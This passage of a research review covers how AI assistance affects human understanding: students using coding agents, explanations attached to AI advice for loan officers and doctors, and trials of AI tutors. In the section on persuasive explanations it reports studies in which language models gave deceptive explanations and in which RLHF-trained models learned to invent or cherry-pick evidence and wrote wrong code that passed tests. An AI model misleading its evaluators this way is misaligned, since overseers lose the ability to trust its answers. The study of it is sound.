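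**Avoiding automatic acceptance (correlation).** Balepur's agent users could accept edits one file at a time, all together, or automatically by sending the next request. The seven who at least sometimes accepted each file separately averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, and the six who at least sometimes let edits through automatically averaged 62%. The first group also knew more about web programming beforehand, but the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Even the first group averaged lower than the students who had written their own code.

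Going back to the code probably matters more than clicking a button for each file. In Qiao's study, the students who understood the website better went back about 11 times in a session to look at code they had already written, while the others did so about twice. Retyping the AI's code seems to be wasted effort, since Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference in quiz scores between people who retyped it and people who pasted it.

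One proposal is for teams to require whoever submits a change to answer a few questions about it before it is merged (added to the shared version of the program). Balepur and colleagues had a language model write questions about each student's own code, and nearly all the questions they checked were valid, so such quizzes could take little effort to produce. They used the questions to measure understanding and did not test whether a quiz improves it.

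There is indirect evidence both for and against the idea that expecting a test helps people remember. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people remembered less after relying on an external aid, but the loss almost disappeared if they knew that a memory test was coming. However, according to Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin's participants knew about the quiz and the AI group still did worse. The participants were also told to work as fast as possible, so a quiz may work only if developers have time to prepare for it.

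Quiz questions should be about what the code will do, because people can recognise code without understanding it. For the delivery rule, the author could predict what a £54 basket with a coupon will cost, then run the program to see if the prediction was right. Nobody could answer questions about every line of the Bun port, so a quiz on it would have to cover the translation rules, such as what happens to a check in the released version.

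### Libraries and compilers

One reply is that developers have always relied on code they don't read. They call libraries that other people wrote and use compilers, which turn readable programs into instructions for a processor. Bun includes SQLite, a widely used database, and the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser, and few people who use Bun have read the code of either one.

A developer can use a library knowing only what it is supposed to do, because thousands of other people use it and report its faults, and its maintainers usually understand it well enough to fix them. Code that an agent writes for one shop has none of these advantages, so if it charges the wrong price for an unusual order, no other shop will have found the error first.

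Compilers follow fixed rules, so people can edit the readable program instead of the compiler's output. A request to an agent can't replace the code in the same way, because the same request may produce a different program next time. A request can also be incomplete. For example, "Free delivery over £50" doesn't specify whether the threshold applies before or after a coupon is deducted, so the complete rule is only in the code.

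The Bun port is closer to a compiler's work than most AI-written code, because it had an existing program to match and a very large set of tests. Rust's compiler also rules out some errors. In most of the program, it rejects code that would free the same memory twice, which caused crashes in the old version, so developers no longer have to trace every piece of memory by hand. About 4% of the new code is in sections where the compiler can't guarantee this, and developers still have to be careful there.

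A compiler doesn't check whether a program does what people want. During the port, Claude temporarily set the size of a block of memory to 64 and never replaced that value. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit. The compiler accepted 64 because it is a valid number, and only someone who knew what the number was for could have seen that it was too small.

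The same distinction can help people decide which code to read. A function that converts dates between formats has a clear purpose and is easy to test, so a developer could reasonably treat it like a library. The rules for what customers pay are specific to the shop, so somebody there should know them.

A stronger version of the reply is that the AI can maintain the code too. Bun's team now runs a program that continuously tries unusual inputs and sends any failures to Claude, which writes a fix for people to review. But six of Oertel's participants said a model kept returning broken code however many error messages they gave it. Newer models probably get stuck less often, so developers may need to know less about how each function works. But an owner who doesn't know whether the coupon should come off before or after the delivery check can't tell an agent what to fix.

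## Explaining an AI recommendation to the person who must act on it

The shop owner can run the billing program and see what it charges, but a loan officer who follows an AI's advice may wait years to find out whether it was right. Doctors and managers are often in the same position. When an AI gives reasons with its advice, they might help in three ways. The person and the AI together may make better decisions. The person may get better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Or the person may learn something they still know when the AI is gone. In experiments, one of these can improve without the others.

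### A hundred loan applications

Suppose an AI advises a loan officer on 100 applications, and its advice is right for 80 of them. The officer can only approve or refuse, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision. Without explanations, the officer accepts 70% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. The table compares this with two invented kinds of explanation. A persuasive explanation raises both rates to 90%. A revealing one raises acceptance of right advice to 90% but lowers acceptance of wrong advice to 40%.

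| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 | 72 | 72 |
| Right advice rejected | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14 | 18 | 8 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 74 | 84 |

With the persuasive explanation, the officer makes 12 more correct decisions but also accepts four more pieces of wrong advice, and is no better at telling right advice from wrong. The officer would make 80 correct decisions by accepting all the advice unread. The officer and the AI together do better than the AI alone only with the revealing explanation.

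If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and the person accepts a share a of its advice regardless of whether it is right, then

share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

Raising a from 0.7 to 0.9 changes this share by 0.2 × (2p − 1). The share rises by 12 percentage points when the AI is right 80% of the time, stays the same at 50%, and falls by 4 points at 40%. So a merely persuasive explanation does harm on any type of application that the AI usually gets wrong, even if the AI does well overall.

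Whether the persuasive explanation helps also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It leads the officer to follow 16 more pieces of right advice and 4 more pieces of wrong advice. If following wrong advice does more than four times as much harm as ignoring right advice, the officer is better off without the explanation.

### Explanations that persuade

Many early experiments could not separate persuasion from better judgement, because the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

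In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal (not Hase's co-author), Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose cases on which people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and how confident it was were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation did no better, at 88%.

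Explaining the AI's chosen answer changed which cases people got right. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews and so learned to rely on it less. Only the beer reviews and the law questions fit the abstract's claim that explanations increased acceptance regardless of whether the AI was right.

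People can find an AI's answer more convincing just because its explanation is longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Some answers came with about a hundred words of explanation, some with about 25 to 35, and some with only a phrase such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

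The models' explanations left out useful information about how likely their answers were to be right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, a model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time. People reading its ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. In these responses, people judged more accurately whether the model was right, but they did not answer more of the questions correctly themselves. Most had no specialist knowledge, so realising that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one.

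A wrong explanation can be more persuasive than a true one. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 participants rated their belief in news headlines before and after seeing explanations from the language model GPT-3. The deceptive explanations, which argued that true headlines were false or that false ones were true, were more convincing than the honest ones.

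The researchers in that experiment asked for deception, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a common training method can produce misleading explanations without anyone asking for them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to imitate those judgements, then train the first model to score well with the second. This rewards answers people approve of, which are not always correct.

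Wen and colleagues compared models before and after such training on questions about long passages and on programming problems. The training barely improved accuracy but raised people's approval of the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points. In one version of the passage task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

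The models were small, and the evaluators had only three minutes to check an answer against a passage of several thousand words. For the programming task, the researchers also used two very simple tests as a stand-in for human approval. The effect could be much larger or smaller in current models, but the incentive will remain wherever developers reward models for approval from people who can't check the answer properly.

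### Reasons that are cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it isn't worth the effort. If following an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people have little reason to read it. This was roughly the case with the law questions, where people had to read an argument about as demanding as the question.

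Five studies with 731 people tested the idea using mazes. A simulated AI named the exit that could be reached from the start, and it was right exactly 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the path highlighted on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so a person could find the error by following the path.

In easy and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong answers. In the hardest mazes, which were 50-by-50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Finding the exit unaided in these mazes took a lot of work, but following the path was still fairly easy. Giving the same path in words ("left, up, right") did not help in medium mazes, because people had to translate every word into a step. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being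 right.

The experiment made checking unusually easy because every wrong explanation contained an impossible step. An explanation for a loan or a diagnosis can be wrong without a visible fault. Suppose the AI advises a loan officer to refuse a £10,000 loan because it exceeds a third of the applicant's £28,000 income. The officer can confirm the arithmetic in seconds, but needs years of records to find out whether such borrowers fail to repay. The officer also can't tell from the explanation whether this was the AI's real reason. Highlighting the income on the application would make the arithmetic quicker to check but wouldn't help the officer judge the advice.

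### Doctors and language models

Medicine has the most trials with language models. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In their 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues showed doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

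These results are good news for patients whose doctors would otherwise have no AI. They don't show that the doctors became better at judging the advice, because agreeing more often with a strong AI would also raise accuracy. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in its title. According to *AI Consilium*, Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

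The rate at which doctors follow wrong AI advice can be calculated as a share of all their readings or of only those where the AI was wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those the pathologist adopted its error and became less accurate. That is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of the AI's errors. A hospital can use the 0.2% to estimate how much harm to expect from this AI, but the 10% is a better measure of how well pathologists catch its mistakes. With an AI that was wrong ten times as often, the 0.2% could rise to about 2% even if the same pathologists were just as careful.

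AI advice can also make experts' judgements worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked medical experts to estimate whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so the experts would have done slightly better on this question by never changing their answers to match the AI's. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

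All these studies took place under experimental conditions, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists accepted 70% of the clots the AI flagged at first and 88% by the second year, almost the same change as with the persuasive explanation in the loan example.

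The radiologists may have learned from experience that the AI's flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Either would explain the rise in acceptance. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of whether radiologists read scans correctly. To tell which explanation is right, independent experts would need to read a sample of the flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's opinion.

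### Learning from reasons without the answer

People can follow good advice for years and still not learn to manage on their own. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested how the way an AI presents its advice affects learning. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient, such as fat. Each fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, came up in three different questions. Participants answered the first alone, got help with the second, and answered the third alone.

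The researchers tried three ways of presenting the help, each in a separate experiment with 221 to 268 people. They measured how much of the gap between a first score and a perfect score each person closed, so going from 50% to 75% is a gain of 0.5. For comparison, participants answered some questions without AI and got only "Correct" or "Not quite" as feedback.

| What people saw | Gain with the AI's help | Gain afterwards, alone | Gain afterwards without AI |
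|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after giving their own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions while people had them, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to more learning than no help. A person who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat still has to notice which meal contains avocado, but can skip that step if the answer is also shown. A second sample of participants gave the same results.

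This is better evidence than Shen and Tamkin's comparison of styles of using AI, because Gajos and Mamykina randomly chose which ideas each person got help with.

Leaving out the answer worked, and so did giving feedback. In all three experiments, people learned well when they answered without AI and then saw whether they were right, along with the same kind of explanation. But they learned nothing extra when they answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation and explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may take feedback on an answer more seriously than optional advice from a system they know can be wrong.

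The median participant in the first version of the experiment finished in six minutes, so nobody knows whether the learning lasted even a day. The AI was always right, and a single fact nearly settled each question. Explanations without the answer could work much less well when a case depends on a dozen facts. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the explanations alone (0.39) than those who don't (0.26), so the approach may widen differences between people.

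### Scientists who trust an AI

Scientists act on AI recommendations when they let a system choose a hypothesis or analyse their data. Messeri and Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists who do this can produce more while understanding less, and cite experiments in which people overestimated their knowledge after answering test questions with an AI's help or searching the internet. Scientists who treat AI as a colleague with superhuman abilities could easily make the same mistake.

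One result is the illusion of explanatory depth. A physicist might see how well Vafa's network predicted orbits and wrongly conclude that it had found the law of gravity. Messeri and Crockett add two other illusions that affect whole fields. Scientists may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. They may also believe that an AI has no point of view, although it reflects the assumptions of its developers and training data.

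Messeri and Crockett compare the outcome to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. They point out that when online studies became popular in the social sciences, researchers relied more on asking people about their behaviour and less on observing it, because questionnaires are easy to put online. If AI had a similar effect across science, fewer people would use other methods that could expose its errors. More accurate models would not solve this problem, and might make it worse because people would trust them more.

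The evidence for the first illusion comes mainly from studies of the general public and students, though scientists are probably susceptible too. The argument about whole fields is a prediction. Messeri and Crockett see little risk when scientists use AI for work they could do themselves.

One reply, like Nguyen's about mathematics, is that scientists have always depended on things they don't fully understand. In a published debate by Marelli, Botvinick and colleagues, Schulz and colleagues argue that working with language models is not fundamentally different from working with human collaborators. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) answers a different critic, arguing that scientists can take responsibility for AI whose workings they can't see, partly because human minds are opaque in similar ways. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) responds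 that when scientists rely on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the matter and has to answer for it.

Another reply is that a field can correct the illusions of its members. *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* argues this against the essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, which it accuses of mistaking individual limitations for failures of the whole system. A scientist who overestimates an explanation may do little harm if a colleague tests it with other methods. But Messeri and Crockett worry that fewer colleagues will be using other methods, so this reply works only while a field's methods remain diverse.

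Patients can also die if a treatment is delayed until someone understands how it works. Heidari and Mohseni accept that doctors should use treatments that have passed clinical trials even if nobody knows how they work, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. They propose recording such findings as verified but not yet understood and prioritising research that explains them. They concede that this research takes money away from finding new treatments.

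Stuart is more hopeful in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, arguing that AI can increase scientists' understanding when they use it to build their own skills. The nutrition experiment suggests that people can do this, but may not when they already have the answer. None of these replies shows that scientists judge their own understanding accurately. Researchers could test this by asking scientists to predict how an AI-assisted result would change if they left out one variable, and to rate their confidence in the prediction.

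### Choosing what to show

Whether to show the AI's answer first depends on what the organisation wants. In an emergency, the doctor should probably see it at once. A bank training a new loan officer could show only that the loan is 36% of the applicant's income and let the trainee decide. The bank should then tell the trainee whether the decision was right, since explanations after definite feedback also worked well in the nutrition experiment.

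Gajos and Mamykina cite earlier work in which asking people to decide before seeing the advice reduced over-reliance, although it did not produce learning in their own experiment. But Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which similar measures made people reject more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice. A hospital that asks its experienced doctors to decide first should therefore expect them to reject some good suggestions too.

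A doctor who wants an independent second opinion from an AI should withhold their own diagnosis until the AI has answered. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) finds that doctors' views can push an AI toward either kind of recommendation. An AI that has read the doctor's diagnosis may agree with it for that reason alone, and the doctor would then become more confident without any new evidence.

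The most useful reasons are ones the reader can check faster than they can redo the whole case. A doctor can easily check "The patient's potassium is low" against the laboratory report, especially with a link to the right line. A doctor told that "the overall picture is typical of this disease" mostly has to trust the AI. A designer could test each type of reason by planting errors in it and measuring how many people catch them in the time they normally have.

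If people can't check the reasons in that time, it may be better to show only the advice and a confidence level. In Bansal's experiment, this worked as well as giving explanations, and it is quicker to read. The confidence level has to be accurate, meaning that about 80% of the recommendations marked 80% turn out to be right. The reasons should still be available on request, because an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs something specific to dispute.

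An organisation can measure the effect of its choice by recording the person's first decision, the AI's advice, the final decision and the outcome. With enough cases, it could fill in its own version of the loan table and see whether explanations help its staff reject wrong advice. A bank can do this only partly, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out how often the AI's refusals are wrong, it would have to approve a small random sample of the applications it would normally refuse and accept some losses.

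## Designing an AI tutor that leaves the learner the hard part

In the nutrition experiment, people learned more when the AI gave its reasons and left them to choose the meal. An AI tutor can apply the same idea to every step of a lesson, because it can adjust how much it reveals based on what the learner writes. Trials with pupils and students suggest that a tutor can easily reveal too much, and that learners may stop using one that reveals too little.

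### Why effort produces learning

How well people do during practice is a poor guide to what they can do later. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it recalled 81%, and those who had practised remembering recalled 75%. After a week, the rereaders recalled only 42%, while the others recalled 56%. Retrieving something from memory makes it easier to retrieve again, and students who reread don't get that practice.

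Spacing out practice helps for a similar reason. Someone who returns to a topic after several days has forgotten part of it and has to work to recall it. They do worse in that session than someone who crams everything into one evening, but they usually remember more a month later.

Attempting a problem before anyone explains it can also help, even if the attempt fails. In *Productive Failure in Learning Math*, Kapur (2014) compared school students who tried to solve a problem about the spread of data before a lesson on standard deviation with students who had the lesson first. Those who tried first understood the concept better and did better on new kinds of problems. They had found out what a measure of spread needs to do, so they could see why the standard formula works.

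Researchers call this productive struggle, meaning that students learn through effort on a problem that is hard but manageable. Plenty of effort is unproductive. For example, a student who doesn't know what a prime number is will gain little from an hour alone with a theorem about primes.

### A plain chatbot and a guarded tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) compared two AI tutors among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

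The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, instructed to help with the current problem. The third group had a guarded tutor, also based on GPT-4, instructed to ask for the pupil's work first, give small hints, and never write out the full solution. Teachers supplied this tutor with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

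Adding the estimated effects to the average of the classes without AI gives these scores out of 100:

| | Practice, with help | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guarded tutor by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, though the true effect could be anywhere from about 3% to 30% lower. Pupils who had used the guarded tutor scored about the same as those who had used only books, with a possible effect of anywhere from 9% lower to 7% higher.

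Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were mostly copying the chatbot's answers. When the chatbot made logical errors on a practice problem, pupils did worse on that problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. This suggests that the loss didn't come from learning the chatbot's wrong methods, even though it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. Copying also fits the message logs, in which pupils most often just asked the plain chatbot for the answer.

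The experiment can't show which safeguard prevented the loss, because the guarded tutor both held back solutions and had correct ones to work from. The guarded tutor also taught no more than books did, although its pupils believed they had done significantly better. The exam came right after practice, so it didn't measure what pupils remembered a month later.

### Giving up sooner

The loss may come partly from people trying less hard. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults a series of fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some could ask GPT-5, which had the solution to each problem and would give it immediately. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone solved three more alone.

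The group that had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who couldn't do fractions could solve three with the AI's help but not without it, so the AI group probably contained more of them.

A second experiment, with 667 people, removed this flaw by testing everyone before the AI became available. The gap shrank, with the AI group scoring 71% and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores.

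Most of the loss came from people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI and their pay didn't depend on getting the problems right, so those who wanted answers may have cared less. Adults are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes, so lost practice and lower motivation are more plausible causes than lost knowledge.

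The effort of looking things up may also help people learn. In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, Melumad and Yun (2025) report seven experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants learned about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either an AI's summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who read the summary felt they knew the topic less deeply, and they wrote shorter and less original advice. This happened even when the summary and the links contained the same facts. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn more from sources when they have to find and combine them themselves.

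Writing advice tests knowledge only indirectly, though, and a direct test gave the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Access to AI raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain lasted at least a week. The quality of unaided essays changed little.

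One way to reconcile this with the Turkish trial is that an AI's answer replaces the practice needed to learn a procedure, but its explanation can be the material a learner studies to learn facts and concepts.

### Four more trials

At Harvard, 194 physics students each took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class where they worked on problems together (Kestin et al., 2025, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*). In a later talk, Miller and Kestin said students learned more quickly with the tutor, with gains "approaching a standard deviation". According to the broadcaster KQED, Kestin gave the tutor the same feedback notes he planned to use in class and told it to encourage students to try each problem before it revealed the answer.

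The effect is very large, especially since the comparison was with a good class. But each comparison covered a single lesson, with a test soon afterwards on exactly what the lesson had taught. Effects measured that way tend to be larger than effects on a general exam at the end of a year.

A longer trial in Sierra Leone, reported in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) by Google and the organisation Fab AI, covered 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which leads pupils through a problem with questions, in half of their lessons. The average gain was 0.26 SD across all pupils, including those who never used the tool; 69% used it. The reported significance level implies a range of about 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. Google DeepMind reports in Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra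 Leone and beyond* (2026) that stronger pupils gained most.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Low-performing pupils used the practice site Khan Academy during remedial mathematics sessions, with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, that coached them without giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other studies had found for Khan Academy without AI.

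Pupils seldom used the tutor, and *One Click Away* reports that when they did, they rarely discussed mathematics with it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student but that "most students don't use it that way". In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasizes the estimated gain of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. That figure describes the whole programme, so it isn't evidence that the AI tutor helped.

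The worst result came from the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses, which had 2,379 students in all. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant. Across all courses, the gap was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Students with access also took part much less in online quizzes, discussions and assignments.

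Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused this, because only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it. About 40% of those used it only once. If it affected nobody else, their grades would have had to fall by

0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.9 SD

which would take a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%. A few sessions with a chatbot could hardly do that. Offering the assistant might have changed how everyone studied, for example by suggesting that the university approved of AI for coursework. But the instructors graded their own students, and with only 15 on each side, a few strict markers could have produced much of the gap by chance. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, and better evidence that students may ignore a tutor when nobody builds it into the course.

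### What may separate the results

| Trial | Who decided when to use the AI | Did it hold back answers? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, plain chatbot | Researchers, in class | No | −0.2 SD |
| Turkey, guarded tutor | Researchers, in class | Yes | About 0 |
| Harvard | Lecturer, for a set lesson | Until students had tried | Nearly +1 SD |
| Sierra Leone | Teachers, in half of lessons | Mostly | +0.26 SD |
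| Tennessee | Pupils | Yes | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| Maryland | Students | Rarely | −0.29 to −0.37 SD |

The largest gains came where a teacher had planned what learners would do with the AI, and other trials fit this pattern. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD, measured mostly with supervised exams on paper. In Arizona, teachers chose which problems pupils practised with a tutor called Goblins. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week with it, whereas often only about 5% of pupils use educational software as its makers recommend. The pupils who solved that many scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who solved fewer, but they may also have been more motivated.

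A teacher's plan may work mainly by getting students to use the tutor. In Sierra Leone most pupils used the tool, while in Maryland most students never opened it. The quality of the AI's teaching doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to learning, since *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an admission test for graduate study.

Prior skill probably matters as well. Harvard students can learn by struggling with a physics problem that would defeat most people, and stronger pupils also gained most in Sierra Leone. The Tennessee pupils were behind in mathematics, so some may not have been able to use hints that assumed last year's material. But the Tennessee and Harvard trials also differed in length, in the test used and in the pupils' ages, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of skill.

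Only the Turkish trial compared a tutor that held back answers with one that didn't, in the same school and on the same problems. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and also found tutors with such safeguards more promising than general chatbots. However, the Tennessee results show that withholding answers is not enough, and Harvard's tutor eventually revealed them.

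### A lesson on one step of a proof

Suppose a student is reading a proof that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p greater than 3. For example, 5² − 1 is 24 and 7² − 1 is 48. The student gets stuck at the line "p is odd, so (p − 1)(p + 1) is divisible by 8" and asks an AI tutor why it is true.

The tutor first has the student attempt the problem by asking what they can say about p − 1 and p + 1. The student replies that both are even, so their product is divisible by 4. This is correct but not enough, and the student now knows that one more factor of 2 is missing.

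Requiring an attempt can fail if the student types "don't know" just to get help, or knows too little to try anything. Forcing everyone to wait is a crude solution. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that students with unrestricted access to a tutor did better than those who had to spend ten minutes reading alone first. Reading is different from attempting a problem, so this doesn't refute Kapur, but it suggests that the tutor should ask for some work rather than impose a fixed delay.

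Next, the tutor has to find out what the student is missing. It asks whether the product of any two even numbers is divisible by 8. The student tries 2 × 6, gets 12, and says no. So the student understands even numbers but hasn't used the fact that p − 1 and p + 1 are only two apart. Without this question, the tutor might have explained even numbers at length.

A wrong diagnosis wastes the student's time or creates a new confusion. The Turkish teachers reduced this risk by listing likely mistakes. For a problem about a line parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, they told the tutor that students might give the slope as 2, by reading off the number in front of x. The correct slope is 2/3, which students can find by rearranging the equation to y = (2/3)x + 5/3.

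The tutor then offers hints in order, each revealing more than the last:

1. Write down p − 1 and p + 1 for p = 5, 7, 11 and 13.
2. Which number in each pair is divisible by 4?
3. One of any two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4. What does that say about their product?

The student lists the pairs 4 and 6, 6 and 8, 10 and 12, and 12 and 14. After the second hint, they notice that each pair contains a multiple of 4 and that the other number supplies the missing factor of 2.

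A student in a hurry can click through all the hints until the last one nearly gives the answer away, as users of older tutoring programs often did. Every Learner Everywhere's *Creating an AI Tutor to Support Precalculus Students When They Need It* describes a tutor that lets students choose between a quick hint, step-by-step guidance (the default) and a detailed explanation. This relies on students to judge how much help they need. A stricter tutor would ask for a new attempt before each further hint and give no credit for a step until the student had done a similar one without hints.

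None of the three hints contains the complete argument, but withholding it works only if the student keeps using the tutor. According to press coverage listed by EdWorkingPapers, the Tennessee pupils largely stopped using Khanmigo when it wouldn't give them answers. In Turkey, staff stood in the room to make sure pupils opened nothing else, but a student at home can paste the line into another chatbot. If a student is still stuck after the third hint, the tutor could work through a different problem in full, such as why the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6, and then return to the original one.

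Once the student has the idea, the tutor asks for an explanation. The student writes, "One is a multiple of 4 and the other is even, so you get 4 × 2." Since a student could have copied most of this from the third hint, the tutor also asks whether the argument holds for p = 9, which isn't prime. It does, since 8 × 10 is 80, a multiple of 8, and a student who can explain why understands that the step only needs p to be odd. An AI that marks explanations generously would accept a weaker answer. Human tutors can also ask follow-up questions, and *What's Old Is New* (2026) reports better learning in a probability course that graded students on weekly small-group tutorials instead of written homework.

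The tutor should give less help with the next step, which is to show that (p − 1)(p + 1) is divisible by 3. It offers only one hint, to look at p − 1, p and p + 1 together. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, and it can't be p. The tutor should decide how much to help based on what the student has just managed alone, because reducing help on a fixed schedule leaves weak students stuck and gives strong ones hints they don't need. Grace Liu's participants lost access to their AI all at once, and nobody has tested whether withdrawing it gradually would have prevented the drop in their scores.

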